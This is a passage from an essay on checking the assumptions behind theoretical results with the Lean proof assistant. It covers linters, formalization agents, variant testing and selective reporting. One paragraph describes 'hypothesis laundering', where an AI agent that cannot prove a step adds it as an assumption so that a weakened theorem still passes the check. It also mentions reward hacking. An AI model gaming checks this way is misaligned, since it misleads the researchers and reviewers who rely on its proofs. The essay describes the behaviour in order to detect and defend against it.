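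Other work supports the milder conclusion. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on a 1991 economics result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that agents shift effort towards tasks that others can measure. Their model uses different mathematics, but its tasks also compete for a limited resource, the agent's effort, so agreement between the two models does little to test the second row.

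### Unused and missing hypotheses

Proof assistants such as Lean can help check what a result depends on. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, includes "linters", programs that look for suspicious code. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) describes one that checks whether each hypothesis of a theorem appears in a later hypothesis, the conclusion or the proof. If a hypothesis appears in none of these, the theorem holds without it, which *Growing Mathlib* (2025) calls a "free" generalization. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes instructions for AI agents to leave no unused hypotheses in their theorems.

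If someone wrote the harm-predicting half of the omitted-attributes theorem in Lean, with "more is always better" as a separate hypothesis, this linter would flag that hypothesis. It could miss the hypothesis if it were bundled with others that the proof uses. In an online discussion, Agnew (2022) gave the example of a proof about groups, which are structures where every element has an inverse. If the proof never uses inverses, it also works for monoids, which needn't have them. But Lean bundles a group's properties together, and the theorem probably uses another part of the bundle, such as multiplication, so the linter wouldn't flag anything. The author would have to replace "group" with "monoid" and see whether the proof still works.

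The linter also examines only one proof. A hypothesis that this proof uses may be unnecessary in another.

Missing hypotheses are easier to detect, because Lean doesn't accept a proof with a gap. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to translate a widely cited 2006 physics paper, chosen partly because he expected no errors. The 2006 paper's main theorem states when an energy function has a lower limit. He found that the theorem fails for some functions on the boundary between stable and unstable, and verified a counterexample in Lean. He expects little effect on later research, since many physicists use a simpler condition that the error doesn't affect. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, found unstated assumptions in standard textbooks on statistical learning theory, much as Coretto did in classical statistics.

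### Cheaper variants

Formalizing a research paper by hand can take an expert weeks, so few theorists would have done it for a single paper, let alone for several variants of each theorem. AI has changed this. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, and that a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir".

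*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes AI agents that translate a whole paper into Lean and consult its author about ambiguities and repairs. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. All 12 results in one paper held as printed, but 5 of 7 in another and 15 of 29 in the third needed revision. In one case, the proof used a stronger condition than the paper stated, and the agents found a counterexample where the paper's formula gave an effect of 3/2 but the true effect was 3/4. The system also links each hypothesis in Lean to the corresponding assumption in the paper and marks any that are missing from the text, which would fill in much of the assumption table.

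Authors could use the same tools to explore variants. *Learn then Bet* (2026) separates a "Challenge", which contains the assumptions and conclusion without a proof, from a "Solution", which contains the proof. A program checks that the two have the same statement and definitions. An author could write one Challenge for each relaxed assumption and ask an AI to prove or refute it. A proof would show that the relaxed assumption can replace the original, and a counterexample would show how the conclusion can fail under the relaxed assumption. If the AI found neither, the author could write "unknown".

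The separation matters because an AI agent that can't prove a step can add it to the theorem as an assumption, whether or not it intends to cheat. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this "hypothesis laundering" in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. The weakened theorem still passes Lean's check. In a robustness analysis, an agent could restore the assumption the author wanted to remove, making a fragile result look robust. Wei and colleagues use a separate agent to trace each hypothesis to the source text or to a technical requirement of Lean. That agent also checks definitions, where an extra assumption is harder to spot.

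None of this checks whether the definitions fit the world. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment". Its code contains the comment "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes", but Lean doesn't check comments, so the proofs would be just as valid without it. Lean could also confirm that the omitted-attributes theorem needs a low floor, but somebody would have to study real communities to learn how far their well-being can fall.

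### The costs

Reading time is scarcer than space. NeurIPS limits papers to nine pages, but appendices and the checklist don't count. Relaxing each of seven assumptions separately, in one way, gives 7 variants, but changes that are harmless separately can invalidate the result when combined. There are 21 pairs and 128 combinations in all, counting the original. AI could attempt all of them, but somebody would have to check that the statements made sense. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that groups of agents produced more notes, drafts and proofs in a few weeks than its authors could review in months. Authors should probably test each assumption separately, then only the pairs that seem likely to interact.

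Selective reporting is more serious. An author could relax seven harmless assumptions, leave the critical one alone, and call the theorem robust. Leamer's complaint about economists would then apply to theorists. Authors could reduce this risk by listing the variants before trying to prove them and reporting every failure. Reviewers could also reasonably ask for a variant of their own choosing, now that trying one takes little effort.

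Even an accurate table could draw attention away from assumptions that nobody has listed. Mathlib's maintainers similarly noticed that when they began publishing regular counts of certain maintenance problems, contributors tended to focus on those, so they started a separate list of problems that are harder to count. A theory paper could likewise add a short paragraph on what its model leaves out, with Shimi's six assumptions as a starting point.

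A strict standard could also discourage early theory. The first model of a new problem may have no known relaxations, and its author may not know which assumptions matter. If reviewers treat every "unknown" as a defect, authors will prefer familiar models whose tables they can fill in. NeurIPS already tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, and the same rule should apply to entries marked "unknown".

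The amount of evidence required should depend on the claim. If Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claim only that omitting something from a proxy *can* be disastrous, their proof and one example that meets its conditions are enough. Anyone who uses the theorem to predict that a particular system *will* cause a disaster also has to fill in the last column for that system.
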